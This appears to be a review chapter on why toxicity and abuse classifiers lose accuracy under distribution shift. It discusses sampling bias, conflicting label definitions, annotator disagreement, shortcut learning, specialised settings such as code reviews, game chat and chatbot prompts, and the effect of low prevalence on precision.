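The best-known study of how sampling affects a classifier is by Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*. They distinguish explicit abuse, which uses abusive words ("stop editing this, you dumbass"), from implicit abuse, which does not ("i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman"). To estimate how much of each a dataset contains, they counted the abusive posts that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words.

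They compared six datasets after reducing every label to abusive or not. Three teams had started from something close to a random sample and added extra abuse, which Wiegand and colleagues call boosted random sampling. The other three had chosen the topics or search terms themselves, which they call biased sampling. To make the scores comparable, they trained the same fastText classifier on each dataset and tested it in-domain:

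| Dataset | Posts | Abusive | Sampling | Explicit share of abuse | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (Kaggle) | 312,737 | 10% | boosted random | 77% | 0.88 |
| Founta's tweets | 59,357 | 14% | boosted random | 76% | 0.87 |
| "Flames" from various sources | 1,525 | 32% | boosted random | 65% | 0.83 |
| Hate speech from Yahoo and elsewhere | 3,438 | 14% | biased | 51% | 0.72 |
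| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 16,165 | 35% | biased | 44% | 0.81 |
| Facebook posts labelled for aggression | 15,000 | 58% | biased | 33% | 0.70 |

The scores mostly fall as the share of explicit abuse falls. The exception is Waseem and Hovy's tweets, where more than half of the abuse is implicit by this count, yet the classifier scored 0.81.

Wiegand and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with abusive tweets, using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would predict. For Founta's tweets, the top ten are all slurs, insults and swear words. For Waseem and Hovy's, they include "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because the search used to collect the tweets had returned many about whether women should commentate on football, which were often sexist, and few ordinary tweets about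 football.

The classifier then flagged 350 (70%) of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. On inspection, at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 325 of the flags were false alarms.

This result shows that covariate shift can do damage that looks like concept shift. Everyone would agree that a tweet about last night's match is harmless, so P(y | x) for the whole tweet is the same inside and outside the corpus. But fastText averages the contributions of individual words, and the chance that a tweet is abusive *given that it contains "football"* is very different inside the corpus, because the corpus contains an unrepresentative selection of football tweets.

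When Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words that had no obvious connection with abuse, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, the classifier's in-domain score fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Deleting the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used gave a score of 0.76. Some of those search terms were associated with abuse ("WomenAgainstFeminism") and others with its absence ("gamergate"). Wiegand and colleagues note that more biased words surely remained, since they looked only at the top 100.

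The other two biased datasets have the same problem. "Hollywood" and "CBS" are among the most predictive words in the Yahoo set, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the media, and common Arabic names predict aggression in the Facebook posts. Wiegand and colleagues also found the concentration of authors that Arango and colleagues reported in the same year. Two other teams had used author information as a classifier feature and tested this only on Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

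### Which samples transfer

Wiegand and colleagues then tested each of the six classifiers on the other five datasets. These are the averages of their macro-F1 scores, grouped by how the teams had sampled:

| | Tested on boosted random samples | Tested on biased samples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on boosted random samples | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Trained on biased samples | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on Founta's tweets, only about 0.01 lower than one trained on those tweets. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored between 0.53 and 0.62 on the other datasets.

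Wiegand and colleagues give two reasons why some classifiers work better than others on comments from other sites. Explicit insults carry over from site to site, and a broad sample contains harmless comments about many topics, which stops the classifier from treating a topic as a sign of abuse. The size of the training set is probably not the main reason. A classifier trained on the 1,525 posts of the flames dataset scored 0.72 on the Wikipedia comments and 0.73 on Founta's tweets, while one trained on ten times as many tweets from Waseem and Hovy scored 0.61 on both.

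The result in the top right cell is less encouraging. Better sampling of the training data did little to improve performance on biased datasets, which contain more implicit abuse and more peculiar topics. A model trained on swearing is therefore unlikely to work well on a site where most insults are implied.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to sampling, since the six datasets also come from different sites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the two by applying both kinds of sampling to the same source. They drew random samples of 20,000 posts, and samples of 20,000 posts containing topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism", separately from the Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments. They trained and tested a word-based classifier on each sample.

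The topic samples were harder to classify, as Wiegand and colleagues would predict, but the effect was smaller. Razo and Kübler put it at about 1%, which seems too low given their own scores. Averaged over the two classes, these give a macro-F1 of 0.81 for the random Wikipedia samples and 0.75 for the topic samples, and 0.65 and 0.62 for Civil Comments. The difference between the two sources was larger, at 16 points for the random samples, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling.

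This correction is fair for in-domain scores, but it weakens the argument about transfer less, because Razo and Kübler never tested a classifier on a different kind of sample from the one it was trained on. Their topic samples were also less skewed than corpora actually collected by topic. They picked posts from corpora that already covered many topics, whereas Waseem and Hovy searched all of Twitter for a few controversies and ended up with many posts from a few prolific authors.

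Their second finding is that the share of explicit abuse depends heavily on the lexicon. For the random Wikipedia samples it was 91% with the long lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues had used, 80% with a shorter version, and 64% with a list of 151 words that three native speakers had checked. The long lexicon also listed as abusive at least one word in 77% of the harmless posts, and the shorter one included "aloof" and "gossip". The ranking of datasets by explicit abuse is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, though it is also somewhat shaky.

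### One name, several definitions

Corpora differ in their annotation guidelines as well as in how their comments were sampled. Yin and Zubiaga compared the guidelines of four Twitter datasets and concluded that they define different tasks. Waseem and Hovy told annotators to mark any tweet that uses a sexist or racial slur as hateful, whereas Davidson and colleagues told them that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. A tweet that greets a friend with a slur is hateful under the first rule but probably not under the second. HatEval covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so a vicious tweet about disabled people counts as hateful in Founta's dataset but not in HatEval. A classifier trained on one and tested on the other will be marked wrong on such tweets even if it has learned its training labels correctly.

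Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, tried to measure how far apart the classes in six English datasets are. They used a fastText model to represent each word as 300 numbers, averaged the word vectors in each message, and then averaged the message vectors in each class to get one point per class. They compared these points by cosine distance.

Davidson's "hate speech" was close to HatEval's "hate speech" and to the "identity hate" class of the Wikipedia comments, but much farther from Waseem and Hovy's "hate speech", "sexism" and "racism". Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to the "toxic" Wikipedia comments than to the "misogyny" class of another Twitter dataset. The two broadest labels, "toxicity" for the Wikipedia comments and "aggression" for the Facebook posts, were not close to each other, although both are umbrella terms for abusive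 behaviour.

These distances are evidence that a shared label name means little, but they don't isolate concept shift. A class average describes the words in the hateful messages (P(x | y)) and doesn't directly measure how annotators would label a given message. Two teams could follow identical guidelines and still get distant averages if one collected tweets about football and the other about immigration. To measure concept shift alone, both sets of annotators would have to label the same comments.

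The 2020 study by Fortuna and colleagues also found inconsistencies within a single dataset. The Wikipedia labels "obscene" and "insult" are supposed to be kinds of toxicity, but 317 comments are labelled "obscene" and 301 "insult" without also being labelled "toxic".

### Does a model follow its own definition?

It would be convenient if a site could read the definitions and choose the dataset that fits best. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DEFVERIFY*, tested whether a model ends up reflecting the definition that its dataset's creators wrote down. Their procedure has three steps:

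1. Split the definition into aspects, such as which groups count as targets, whether dominant groups like men or white people count, whether stereotypes and slurs count, and whether the text has to incite hatred or violence. Mark each aspect as included, excluded or not mentioned.
2. Train models on the dataset and run them on HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short and deliberately simple test sentences. Khurana and colleagues tagged each sentence with the aspects it involves, and added sentences about dominant groups and sentences that are offensive without being hateful. They expected at least about 80% accuracy on any aspect that the definition covers.
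3. Where the model falls short, search the training data for related words to find out why.

The tests covered six datasets, with two BERT-type models and five training runs for each. Most models failed on aspects named in their training dataset's definition. Davidson's definition covers incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and insults against groups, but the models trained on that dataset did well only on violence. Those trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets did badly on both sexism and racism. Only the DynaHate models met most expectations, and they still flagged attacks on white people, which the DynaHate definition excludes.

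The training data offered some explanations. In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, 0.8% of the tweets mention "trans", and annotators labelled two of those as sexist. The word "black" occurs in 64 tweets, 11 of them labelled racist. Even if a definition covers a group, a model learns very little about that group from a handful of tweets. Some tweets were also mislabelled, such as "A woman must be obedient", which was labelled racist.

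Khurana and colleagues also checked whether datasets with similar definitions transfer better to each other, and found that they don't. The test counted only how many of the hateful posts in the other dataset a model caught, so a model that flags too much would have scored well. The result is still a reason not to choose a dataset by its definition, because the definition affects the model only through the sampling and labelling, and either can cancel its effect.

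### Annotators who disagree

Labels depend on who gives them, even when the comments and instructions are the same. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and all five gave the same rating for only 15% of the comments. Of the comments that all five agreed were toxic, they chose the same set of subtypes, such as insult or threat, for only 0.4%.

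The 85% figure overstates disagreement on an ordinary site. Kumar and colleagues used Perspective to pick comments that people were likely to disagree about, and half of their sample has a Perspective score between 0.5 and 0.8. In a pilot, agreement was 90% for comments scoring below 0.1 and about 65% for those scoring 0.5 to 0.6. One rating of "slightly toxic" against four of "not at all toxic" also counts as disagreement, though it would not change a majority vote.

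Disagreement among annotators limits how well any classifier can score. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a perfect model would estimate that share exactly and predict "toxic", but it would match a randomly chosen annotator only 60% of the time. If the label is instead the majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators, it will be "toxic" 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the perfect model's prediction counts as an error because of which five annotators were chosen.

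The rate at which annotators agree limits how often any model can match their labels. Let *m* be the share of annotators on the majority side for a given comment. The best classifier matches a random annotator with probability *m*, and two random annotators agree with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². The crowd workers in Rahman and colleagues' study agreed 72% of the time on whether a tweet was hateful. If *m* were the same for every tweet, it would be about 0.83, and if it varies, its average must be lower. So no model could match a randomly chosen annotator on more than about 83% of the tweets. The limit is higher for a model scored against majority votes, but it still exists.

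This limit also applies in-domain, so it explains why scores are below 1 but not why they fall on a new dataset. Annotation contributes to distribution shift because different pools of annotators disagree in systematic ways. Holding other traits constant, Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants, 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important (compared with those to whom it was not), and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others being abused, and gender made no significant difference.

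If half of the comparison group calls a comment toxic, odds of 1.64 mean that 62% of LGBTQ+ raters would. Corpora labelled mainly by one group or the other could therefore give the same comment different majority labels, even if the raters had the same instructions. This difference is concept shift, and readers could not detect it from the published definition.

### Shortcuts

The football tweets are an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. During training, "football" reduces errors just as well as a slur does, and an in-domain test won't expose the shortcut because the same accidental pattern runs through the test set. (The name of a group that people often attack can become a shortcut in the same way.)

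Shortcuts can involve combinations as well as single words. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* using PLEAD, a set of posts in which annotators marked the phrases that name a target, make a threat, compare people to animals and so on. People tend to use particular insults against particular groups. If "are terrorists" nearly always follows a mention of Muslims in the training data, a model may learn the pair and miss the same phrase when it is about another group.

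To break the links between targets, hostile phrases and labels, Calabrese and colleagues generated about 364,000 synthetic posts, called U-PLEAD. They wrote a small grammar that combines targets with threats, insults and other phrases from PLEAD, and had language models turn each combination into a post. Every target occurs equally often with every hostile phrase, and every hostile phrase occurs equally often in each class of post, hateful or not. Some of the posts are deliberately implausible.

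In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, to find the threatening phrases in a post. The scores are F1 scores for the recovered annotation:

| Trained on | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| U-PLEAD | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The model trained on PLEAD scored 17 points lower on the synthetic posts in U-PLEAD, even though every threat in them had occurred in its training data. Most of its errors were false negatives. It recognised "should be shot" directly after a slur against lesbians, but not in a sentence reporting that some people believe Indigenous Australians should be shot. The odd style of the synthetic posts could explain some of the loss. But the model trained on U-PLEAD did almost as well on the real posts as the model trained on PLEAD, so the two sets can't be very different.

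Calabrese and colleagues then trained models to sort posts into five classes, four for kinds of hate and one for non-hateful posts, and tested them on new synthetic posts with phrases or combinations absent from U-PLEAD. When they replaced 75% of the PLEAD training posts with synthetic ones, keeping the total the same, the micro-F1 (here the share of posts classified correctly) rose by about 3 points, from around 0.47 to around 0.50. They checked 800 of the test posts by hand and found that 76% had the right label, so label errors explain part of the low scores but not most of it.

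The drop in performance depends on the type of model. Models that mark phrases first and derive the class from them lost less than 2% on the real PLEAD test set. Models that classify the whole post at once, as most toxicity models do, lost about 12%. Calabrese and colleagues attribute this larger loss to the balancing, because if every hostile phrase is equally common in every class, a whole-post classifier cannot use any single phrase to predict the class. Even the phrase-marking models lost nearly 30% when trained only on synthetic posts, because real posts follow patterns that were missing from the training data, which is itself a covariate shift.

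## What goes wrong in specialised communities?

A specialised comment corpus is a labelled set of comments from one community or setting with its own vocabulary and norms. Researchers have built such corpora from code reviews, game chat and conversations with chatbots. General toxicity detectors do badly on all of them, for different reasons. They mistake technical terms in code reviews for abuse, lines of game chat contain only three or four words, and harmful requests to chatbots are often polite.

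### Code reviews and developer chat

In a code review, programmers comment on a colleague's proposed change before it goes into a shared project. These comments are fairly formal and full of jargon. For *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) collected 6,533 of them from Android, Chromium OS and LibreOffice, along with 4,140 messages from an Ethereum chat room on Gitter, a messaging service for developers. They labelled both sets using a rubric that counts insults, threats, sexual references, flirting and all swearing as toxic, but not demeaning words that writers apply to themselves or their own work.

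They then ran five existing detectors on both sets and on 3,000 of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. One of the five, STRUDEL, was made for software developers. It combines Perspective's score with a measure of politeness, and its training data was only 654 comments from GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects. The table gives F1 for the toxic class, with the score for flagging every comment in the last row:

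| Detector | Wikipedia comments | Code reviews | Gitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| STRUDEL | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| DPCNN (a convolutional network), trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| BERT, trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Davidson and colleagues' classifier | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Flagging everything | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

On code reviews, Perspective flagged many non-toxic comments, while the two Jigsaw-trained networks missed most of the toxic ones. Perspective found 76% of the toxic comments, but only 40% of its flags were correct. The networks found only about a quarter of the toxic comments, but about 70% of their flags were correct.

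Every detector lost more on code reviews than on Gitter. Sarker and colleagues note that the Gitter messages contain more abuse (35% against 20%) and more swearing, which most detectors recognise reliably. For Perspective, the share of abuse explains more than half of the gap. If it kept its code-review error rates on a set that was 35% toxic, its F1 would be about 0.67, closing 14 of the 23 points between the two sets. The same calculation raises DPCNN's F1 only from 0.41 to 0.43, so nearly all of its gap comes from missing abuse in code reviews that it would catch in chat.

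Most of the detectors flagged harmless comments containing words that have ordinary technical meanings in programming. Programmers kill processes, execute programs, dump data, remove dead code, use dummy files, clear out junk and garbage, and discuss naked pointers (a kind of memory reference in C++). Some detectors also flagged unfamiliar acronyms in capitals, such as DCHECK. These false alarms are examples of covariate shift, because Wikipedia's annotators would presumably also consider "Remove the old, dead code" harmless.

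Self-deprecation causes a similar error. Developers often call themselves stupid to soften a question or admit a mistake, as in "Maybe a stupid question: where's this variable defined?" Most of the detectors flagged every comment containing "stupid", "dumb" or "idiot". Developers also use these words as insults, so a detector needs to identify whom they describe, and deleting them from its vocabulary would not help.

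Some of the missed abuse is probably due to concept shift. Under the rubric, a message about telling a woman she looked pretty is toxic, but a model trained on Wikipedia comments is unlikely to flag it.

Fewer than 1% of the comments in these projects are toxic, so Sarker and colleagues used Perspective to choose their sample. They took every code review comment it scored above 0.5, plus 3,320 of the roughly 1.3 million others. Perspective's 40% precision should therefore be close to what a project would see in practice, but its 76% recall is too high, because the sample leaves out nearly all the comments in which it could have missed toxicity.

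Retraining on the new labels raised BERT's F1 from 0.37 to 0.73 on code reviews and from 0.66 to 0.86 on Gitter, in tests on held-out comments from the same set. The benchmark also lists an F1 of 0.88 for a retrained DPCNN on code reviews, but this figure is doubtful. The reported precision and recall would imply an accuracy of 95%, but the reported accuracy is 92%, and the same team later got an F1 of 0.78 with this network on a larger set.

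### ToxiCR

Sarker, Turzo and colleagues (2022) used that larger set of 19,651 code review comments to build a detector for software developers, described in *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR*. ToxiCR offers ten learning algorithms and preprocessing steps specific to code, such as removing programming keywords. Its best version, a fine-tuned BERT, had an F1 of 0.889 on toxic comments, against 0.55 for Perspective on the same data. The published version of STRUDEL also scored 0.55, but a reimplementation trained on the new comments reached 0.85.

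The labels seem to have mattered much more than the model's design. Removing keywords raised BERT's F1 from 0.887 to 0.889, which is not a statistically significant difference. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that used word frequencies and a count of swear words reached 0.879, and it trained in about a minute, compared with 27 minutes for BERT.

Training on a community's own comments did not solve the problem of technical words. ToxiCR's best model made 856 errors, and words with a special meaning in software accounted for 40% of its false alarms and 43% of the abuse it missed. It flagged a comment that recommended the command "die", and it missed a harsh remark about "all this junk" because "junk" is nearly always harmless in the training comments. A model that has learned a community's usual meaning for a word can miss its use as an insult. Self-deprecation caused another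 13% of the false alarms and 11% of the misses.

ToxiCR transferred well to a neighbouring setting. BERT trained only on code reviews scored 0.847 on the Gitter messages, and BERT trained on Gitter scored 0.856. The random forest scored higher when trained on code reviews (0.81) than on Gitter (0.78). About 20,000 comments from a related community therefore worked about as well as 4,140 local ones, whereas Karan and Šnajder's Wikipedia comments did not match local data when tried on newspaper comments. The code reviews and Gitter messages share a technical vocabulary, and the ToxiCR team labelled them under essentially the same rubric, so there was little concept shift.

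In the largest application of ToxiCR, described in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) ran it on 101.5 million comments on pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2,828 GitHub projects. ToxiCR flagged about 756,000 comments, or 0.74%. Two raters checked a random 600 of the flagged comments and found 532 toxic, a reported precision of 88.8%.

This is a surprisingly good result for a stream with so little abuse. In its own corpus, ToxiCR wrongly flagged 373 of 15,819 harmless comments, or 2.4%. At that rate it would have raised about 2.4 million false alarms on GitHub, but the checked sample implies only about 86,000. This is probably because the team had filled the corpus with comments that Perspective had flagged as possibly toxic, which are harder to classify than "Looks good, thanks". The difference between the training corpus and GitHub helped the model in this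 case.

The evidence on missed abuse is weaker. ToxiCR found 87% of the toxic sentences in a set from locked GitHub issues, which maintainers had closed to further comments. These discussions are often heated, so the figure may not hold for milder abuse in ordinary comments.

The raters also used ToxiCR's rubric, so they could not detect where it differed from a project's norms. Gaming projects came out seven times as toxic as others, but Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that many of them don't consider profanity offensive. Under the rubric, a flagged swear word counts as a correct detection even if nobody in the project minds it.

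*Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) reports weaker results for ToxiCR on bug reports. The researchers selected 203 GitHub discussions that had high toxicity scores from ToxiCR, a LLaMA language model or, in most cases, both. Human raters found a toxic comment in only 81 of them. The raters may have used a stricter definition of toxicity than ToxiCR's developers, but precision measured on pull requests evidently does not carry over to every other part of GitHub. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) has since added toxicity annotations for more than 124,000 issue and pull request discussions, on the premise that labels suited to GitHub are scarce and expensive.

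### Game chat

Lines of game chat are very short. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, counted an average of 2.4 words per line in DOTA 2, 3.2 in Rainbow Six Siege and 4.0 in For Honor, compared with 55 per comment in Civil Comments. Players also use abbreviations such as "glhf" (good luck, have fun), and in a shooting game, "I'll kill you next round" is a statement about the game rather than a threat.

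General detectors miss most of the abuse in this kind of text. With a threshold of 0.7, Perspective found 24% of the toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege and 38% in For Honor, for F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.50, compared with 0.71 on Civil Comments. Detoxify did slightly better on all three datasets.

Differing definitions of toxicity explain part of this. Ubisoft, which publishes both games, also counts spam and scams as toxic, and spam makes up more than a third of the toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege but only a tenth in For Honor. Perspective was never meant to detect spam, so the difference in definitions is concept shift.

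The very low scores on DOTA 2 seem at least as likely to come from a mistake in the labels or the scoring as from an extreme effect of slang. Perspective's F1 there was 0.02, which Yang and colleagues attribute to slang and short lines. But only 11% of the lines it flagged were toxic, when 24% of all lines are, so flagging lines at random would have been more precise. Detoxify scored 0.06 after training on Civil Comments. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.82 that Yang and colleagues' own model, also trained on Civil Comments alone, scored on the same game, although the 0.82 is on a more generous measure under which flagging nothing scores 0.66.

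ToxBuster is a BERT classifier that takes in the earlier lines of the match along with the current one. It also receives codes for who wrote each line, which team they are on and whether the message went to everyone. When the text is too long, it drops the oldest lines first. Adding this context raised the F1 from 0.77 to 0.83 on Rainbow Six Siege and from 0.82 to 0.85 on For Honor. Most earlier attempts to use context had gained less than a point, but they had usually added only a parent comment or a title. The rest of the conversation helps more when a line is only three words long.

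These scores are not comparable with Perspective's because they are weighted averages over all classes, so the many harmless lines dominate them. A model that flagged nothing would score 0.55 on Rainbow Six Siege and 0.69 on For Honor. Local training clearly helped, but by less than the gap between 0.37 and 0.83 suggests.

The tests of transfer between games are easier to interpret because they all use the same weighted measure. ToxBuster trained on Rainbow Six Siege scored 0.89 on For Honor, against 0.90 for a model trained on For Honor and 0.76 for one trained on Civil Comments. In another test, which kept the separate toxic categories, the Rainbow Six Siege model had no For Honor training data but did about as well on For Honor as a model trained on 62,528 lines from that game. As with code reviews and Gitter, the two games' datasets have similar language, and one team labelled both under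 the same guidelines.

Keeping a separate model for each game becomes expensive as a publisher adds games. In *Unified Game Moderation*, Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025) compared several ways of building a single model for two of Ubisoft's games. The simplest was to pool the data. They also tried training the pooled model further on one game, and adding a marker for the game to each input. The table gives macro-F1 scores, averaged over five runs. The scores are low because the model has to assign individual words to many categories, some of them rare.

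| Training | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each game | 0.428 | 0.388 | 0.408 |
| Both games pooled | 0.451 | 0.399 | 0.425 |
| Pooled, then game 1 again | 0.463 | 0.404 | 0.434 |
| Pooled, with a marker for the game | 0.454 | 0.409 | 0.432 |
| Same model, tested with the marker "unknown" | 0.452 | 0.408 | 0.430 |

Pooling helped both games a little. The game marker, like the dataset-specific blocks in FEDA, lets the model treat a word differently in each game. It added less than a point on average, which is within the variation between runs. The score also barely changed when the marker was set to "unknown", a value that never occurred in training, so the model must have made little use of it. These two games apparently have enough in common that a moderation model hardly needs to tell them apart, but the test can't show whether this would hold for a third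 game from another genre.

Extending the model to other languages was harder. Yang and colleagues took 15 public datasets, many of them from social media, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini relabel them with Ubisoft's categories. They kept only the texts where GPT-4o-mini and the original annotators agreed on whether the text was toxic. They then tested the resulting model on 450 lines of real chat per game and language. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.19 for Japanese, where most of the chat was not normal Japanese, to 0.59 for German. For French, it was 0.45 in one game and 0.36 in the other.

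### Conversations with chatbots

People mostly use chatbots to ask questions and give instructions. A request for a racist joke can be courteous and free of slurs, so it contains few cues for a detector that has learned to recognise insults. Some users also try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules (jailbreaking), often with a long story that looks harmless.

For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people sent to an online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in the spring of 2023. Four researchers labelled the prompts, using Perspective to screen out clearly harmless ones. They found 7.1% of the prompts toxic, including 1.75% that were jailbreaking attempts.

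Perspective, again with a threshold of 0.7, flagged 2.7% of the toxic prompts and had an F1 of 0.05. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 11.7% and had an F1 of 0.21. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, flagged 77%, but only 6% of all the prompts it flagged were toxic, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

To find out how much the training data matters, Lin and colleagues trained the same RoBERTa model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat:

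| Trained on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's comments | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| ToxiGen (machine-generated statements) | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentence openings from web pages) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with earlier chatbots) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Six older datasets combined | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| ToxicChat | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

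Among the older datasets, the one whose setting is closest to ToxicChat's gave the best result, and combining it with five others made the result worse. The model trained on ToxicChat did best overall, even though some of the older training sets were ten times as large. It also caught 84% of the jailbreaking attempts, compared with 5% for the model trained on Jigsaw's comments. But its score of 0.72 is an in-domain result, because the training and test data came from a random split of prompts sent to a single chatbot over two weeks.

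Perspective fails partly because of the threshold applied to its scores. Lin and colleagues treated every prompt that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as harmless and had people label only the rest. In a trial on 720 prompts, this cutoff missed only one of the 48 toxic ones, and it later screened out about 60% of the prompts. The scores therefore contain information about which prompts are toxic, although a threshold of 0.7 discards nearly all of it. But a lower threshold would not have made Perspective a usable detector. At 0.04, fewer than one in five flagged prompts would have been toxic, and Lin and colleagues found no threshold that separated toxic from harmless prompts well.

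Since then, developers have mostly turned to guard models, classifiers trained on chatbot prompts and responses. Many are language models with billions of parameters, which makes them slow and expensive to run on every message. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of much smaller guard models, some with fewer than 100 million parameters, and reports that they match or beat the strongest open models on most of its benchmarks, which include ToxicChat.

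The task has changed along with the models. Opir's training data covers 16 broad categories, including toxicity, cybersecurity, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. There is also a category for harmless text about sensitive subjects, which should reduce false alarms like those that "kill" sets off in code reviews. Some guard models take their definition of harm from written instructions supplied with each message, so a site could state its own rules. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the instructions, and that people rarely keep track of versions of the instructions.

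### Perspective as a research instrument

The studies above tested Perspective against human labels, but much of the research that uses it does not. Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' survey, 18 are critiques and 83 use Perspective as a baseline for other detectors. The remaining 140 use it as a measuring tool. Fifty of these measure toxicity in online discussions, 29 filter training text for language models, and 61 grade what language models write or the prompts people give them. If Perspective scores a community's language wrongly, the error carries over into the study's results.

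Some of these papers also use the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility, without acknowledging the difference. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Gervais and colleagues on tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 against human judgments of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Another study found that Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. Perspective also ignored everything after the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long forum post would not have affected the score. The documentation does not mention this limit.

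Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective caused a different problem. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 texts labelled with Perspective by 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 prompts were rated toxic, down from 21,744, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, although the texts were the same.

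Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks models on toxicity among other things. HELM was about six months old, but the toxicity results changed for 13 models, and one of OpenAI's moved from 35th place to 23rd. The older results came from an older version of Perspective, so the ranking depended partly on when each model was added to the benchmark. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the texts in a comparison at the same time.

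The 2020 benchmark on code reviews may have run into the same problem. Its sample contains 3,213 code review comments that Perspective had scored above 0.5 when Sarker and colleagues collected them. But the precision and recall they report imply that Perspective flagged only about 2,500 comments in the test. On Gitter, the number fell from 1,950 to about 1,670. They do not comment on the difference. Either a new version of the model or a change in how they prepared the text between the two runs would explain it.

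## Why do scores fall when abusive comments are rare?

Fewer than 1% of the comments in Sarker and colleagues' code review projects are toxic, compared with 20% in their benchmark. Even if a model recognises toxic and harmless comments as well in the projects as in the benchmark, most of the comments it flags in the projects can be harmless.

### Precision depends on prevalence

Take *N* comments, of which a share *π* are toxic. A model with recall *r* catches *rπN* of the toxic ones. If its false-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that it flags, is *f*, it also flags *f*(1 − *π*)*N* harmless ones. Precision is the toxic share of everything it flags, and *N* cancels out:

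precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Suppose a model has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If 10% of 10,000 comments are toxic, the model catches 800 of the 1,000 toxic ones and raises 450 false alarms, so its precision is 0.64. If only 0.7% are toxic, it catches 56 of 70 and raises about 497 false alarms, so its precision is 0.10.

| Prevalence | 30% | 10% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
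| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ROC AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.949 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| F1, toxic class | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

(ROC AUC and average precision depend on the whole range of scores. The values here assume that the scores of each class follow a bell curve, with the same width for both.)

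Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class, so the balance between classes does not affect them. ROC AUC is the share of toxic-harmless pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher, and that share stays the same when there are fewer toxic comments of the same kind. Precision depends on both classes, so it falls when toxic comments are rarer, and every metric calculated from it is affected too. Accuracy rises, because the model is right more often on harmless comments than on toxic ones.

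The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flagged comment is toxic are *π*/(1 − *π*) multiplied by *r*/*f*. Here *r*/*f* is 16. At a prevalence of 0.7% there are 142 harmless comments for every toxic one, so *r*/*f* would have to be 142 for half of the flags to be correct. At the same recall, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.56%. Perfect recall at the current false-positive rate would raise the precision only from 0.10 to 0.12.

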